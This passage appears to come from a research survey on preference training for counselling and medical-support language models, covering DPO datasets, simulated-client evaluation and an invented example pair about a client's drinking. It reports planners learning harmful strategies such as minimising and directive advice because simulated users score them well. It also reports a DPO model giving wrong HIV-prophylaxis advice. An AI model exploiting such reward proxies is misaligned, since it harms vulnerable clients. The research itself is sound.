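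In counselling, a planner could select a question about why the client came, and the writer would control only its wording. Softening the wording would then be less likely to remove the question. But the eight strategies in this experiment don't include returning to the client's goal, so it doesn't show whether separating planning from writing would help a model keep returning to it.

### Seven ratings and one preference

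Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, rated several qualities separately and then combined them. With experts in social work and psychiatry, they chose seven criteria:

- empathy
- relevance to the client's situation
- clarity and brevity
- avoidance of harm
- encouragement of self-exploration
- support for the client's autonomy and confidence
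- sensitivity to the client's stage of change, such as helping an ambivalent client explore their motives

For each of about 26,000 client messages, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 20 and had each write a reply. GPT-4o rated every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven criteria, and the average became the overall score. Two replies formed a training pair if their overall scores differed by at least 1 point, which produced 34,329 pairs.

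Like any average, this score can hide a serious fault. A reply rated 2 for autonomy and 5 on everything else averages 4.6, while one rated 5 for autonomy and 3 on everything else averages only 3.3. Developers could keep only the pairs in which the chosen reply is at least as good as the rejected one on every criterion, though this would leave them with less data. Even then, the chosen reply could capitulate to the client, because none of the seven criteria measures whether a reply keeps the client's goal in view, although stage of change comes close.

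Two psychotherapists labelled 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 87% and with the dataset on an average of 88.5%. This is much higher than the agreement Beikzadeh and colleagues found among clinicians, probably in part because the dataset leaves out pairs in which the two responses are similar in quality.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred Llama-3.1-8B's replies to its own.

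| Training | No length limit | Similar length to GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| Repeated DPO on the model's own replies | 87.0% | 77.0% |

For the last row, the model wrote eight replies to each message, and a reward model trained on the dataset picked the best and worst. The updated model then repeated the process. This worked much better than DPO on the fixed pairs, which matched GPT-4o only when the replies were of similar length.

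GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, but two psychotherapists provided a separate check. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's in 82.5% of 200 comparisons, and they preferred the trained model on nearly every criterion. The exception was clarity, where the trained model did worse than GPT-4o when its replies could be any length. One reply to a client who was anxious about making decisions ran to eight paragraphs and asked nine questions. This problem is visible only when the criteria are scored separately, not in the 87% win-rate. Zhang, Eack and Chen acknowledge that the weight on each criterion should ideally depend on the clinical case.

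### Judging a reply by where the conversation leads

A soft reply may be a good move if it helps the counsellor return to the subject later. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by simulating what happens next. At each turn, the counsellor model writes several possible replies. The method continues the conversation from each one for five more messages, three from a simulated client and two from the counsellor, and an evaluator scores the result. The replies with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair if the scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues from the higher-scoring reply.

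The method uses the ordinary DPO loss and changes only the choice of pairs. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B in motivational interviewing (MI) over seven rounds. GPT-3.5 played 96 clients who smoked or were obese, and it also scored the conversations. The average score rose from 3.45 before training to 3.78 for the best model trained without simulated continuations and 3.98 for the best model trained with them. The difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant overall, but the method with continuations scored higher in all seven rounds and peaked in the last, while the other peaked in the fourth.

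The score leaves out most of what persistence means. It averages two questionnaires, one with five questions about satisfaction with the session and one with 17 about the relationship with the counsellor. Only one question is about motivation, and it makes up 10% of the score. Others are about whether the counsellor made the client feel close to it or took charge of the conversation, which is not a strength in MI. If a concession leaves the client pleased but no closer to changing, looking five messages ahead may only make the method favour the concession more strongly.

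Scoring progress towards the goal instead causes other problems when models are optimised for success with simulated people. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four dialogue planners, which are systems that choose a strategy for each turn. The table gives the planners' preference bias in emotional support, using the same measure as *DecoupledESC*. Each column heading names the language model used in the simulations.

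| Planner | GPT-4.1 | LLaMA-3-70B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.73 |
| PPDPP (reinforcement learning) | 1.61 | 1.95 | 0.80 |
| TRIP (reinforcement learning) | 1.80 | 2.16 | 1.28 |
| GDPZero (search through possible continuations) | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| DPDP (learned planner plus search) | 1.32 | 1.38 | 0.55 |

The two reinforcement learning planners became more biased than a prompted model in every case, while the two that used search became less biased. Search didn't help consistently in the other two tasks, price negotiation and persuasion.

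The simulated user appears to be the main source of the bias. Huang and colleagues tried every combination of three language models as planner, user and evaluator, and found that changing the user altered the choice of strategies most. When they gave the simulated users varied personalities, bias rose in all 36 comparisons, although they report that the differences were not statistically significant. The 96 client profiles in Baruch and colleagues' experiment therefore may not offer much protection against this bias, since GPT-3.5 played all of them.

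In another experiment, the researchers added bad strategies to the options. For emotional support, these were minimising the person's problem, interrupting, confronting and directing. Over ten rounds of training, two planners used the bad strategies more and more, often with higher success rates in simulation. Quick directive advice seems to make a simulated person report feeling better, whether or not it would help a real one.

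These planners didn't learn from preference pairs, and the researchers had to prompt the language model to use the bad strategies. But Baruch and colleagues' method also depends on how a simulated client reacts. If the client yields to pressure too easily, a score based on progress could favour confronting the client, just as one based on satisfaction could favour giving in to them.

### Soothing replies and medical content

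Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, tried to add comfort without losing medical information. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 50,000 online exchanges between patients and doctors so that the patients sounded frightened, anxious, embarrassed, frustrated or distrustful and the doctors sounded soothing. The instructions said to keep the original information. In each preference pair, the soothing version was the chosen reply and the doctor's original was the rejected one, so training treated real medical answers as examples to avoid.

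The table compares three ways of training Llama-3.2-1B on this data. KTO trains on single replies labelled good or bad instead of on pairs. Overlap is the BLEU-1 score, roughly the percentage of a reply's words that also appear in the doctor's original.

| Training | Emotional support (0 to 1) | Overlap with the doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |
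| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |

DPO produced the most supportive replies but matched the doctors' wording less closely than SFT or KTO did. It still matched more closely than the untrained model, so these figures don't show that DPO removed medical knowledge. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical quality, because added reassurance lowers it even when every fact remains, and a wrong answer can share many words with a right one.

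In one published example, a patient had burning feet a month after stopping an antidepressant they had taken for only a few days. The SFT model's response suggested a nerve problem and recommended a neurologist and an MRI scan. The DPO model's response expressed sympathy and suggested an appointment and unspecified medications and lifestyle changes. The KTO model's response wrongly attributed the symptom to long-term use of the drug, although the model had the highest overlap score of the three.

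Another patient feared HIV after a condom broke, but had tested negative several times over the previous three months. The DPO model responded kindly but promised antiretroviral medication to reduce the risk. This was bad advice because preventive treatment has to start within about three days of exposure.

Two examples can't show how common such errors are, and a model this small would make many mistakes anyway. Tsai and Chen acknowledge that the emphasis on comfort can displace information. They checked medical content by word overlap and by asking another model which reply was most knowledgeable, with no review by clinicians. A second set of pairs could protect the content more directly if both replies were equally soothing but the rejected one left out or misstated the medical advice.

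### A pair for the client who drinks five or six beers

The same approach suggests a pair for the client who has five or six beers over an evening. The two replies should pursue the client's goal equally and differ only in attunement. These replies are invented, and the scores apply Chen and colleagues' rules:

| | Reply | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | "Five or six beers feels manageable to you when they're spread over the evening, and what you do about it is your decision. What made you want to talk about your drinking?" | 3 | 3 |
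| Rejected | "Five or six beers only feels manageable to you because they're spread over the evening, and that's not a good way to look at it. What made you want to talk about your drinking?" | 3 | 0 |

Both replies mention the amount, ask the same open question and are similar in length. The chosen reply reflects the client's view without endorsing it, which matters because agreeing with a harmful conclusion doesn't count as attunement under the scoring rules.

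The rejected reply argues with the client but doesn't mention binge drinking or tell the client to cut down. Either addition would make it push the goal harder than the chosen reply. That kind of contrast may have made Chen and colleagues' models somewhat less persistent.

Training on many pairs like this should teach a model to reflect a client's view and leave the decision to the client, instead of arguing. It would do little to teach the model to ask the question, because the question appears in both replies. The question's effect on the DPO loss wouldn't cancel exactly, since different words come before it in each reply. It would cancel exactly if both replies began with the question, but the replies would sound less natural.

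The pair also wouldn't teach the model to avoid giving in. A warm reply that dropped the subject would be as attuned as the chosen reply, so training could make it more likely too. A second pair could use the same chosen reply and a rejected reply that starts with the same sentence but continues, "It sounds as if you've found a way that works for you." Both replies would be about equally attuned, so training on that pair would reward persistence.

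The quality of the chosen reply may matter more than how precisely it contrasts with the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that DPO's results depended mainly on the quality of the chosen replies and less on the rejected ones. Changing only the rejected replies would leave the less persistent chosen replies in Chen and colleagues' data unchanged.

Isolating attunement this tightly has two drawbacks. First, the rejected reply may not resemble the model's real mistakes. Qwen3-8B's actual reply to this client did mention binge drinking, and penalising replies that a model rarely gives may change little. Developers could edit the model's own confrontational replies instead, but every edit that makes the two replies match more closely could make the rejected one less typical. Second, the pair doesn't teach the model how to tell a client that five or six beers can count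 as binge drinking, which some clients may need to know.

The second drawback is a risk of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues linked this to pairs of replies that the model represents similarly, and it would probably represent the two replies here that way. Some of the lost probability could go to replies that simply agree with the client. Developers could reduce the risk by adding an SFT term, as that study did, and by checking which replies the model gives more often after training.
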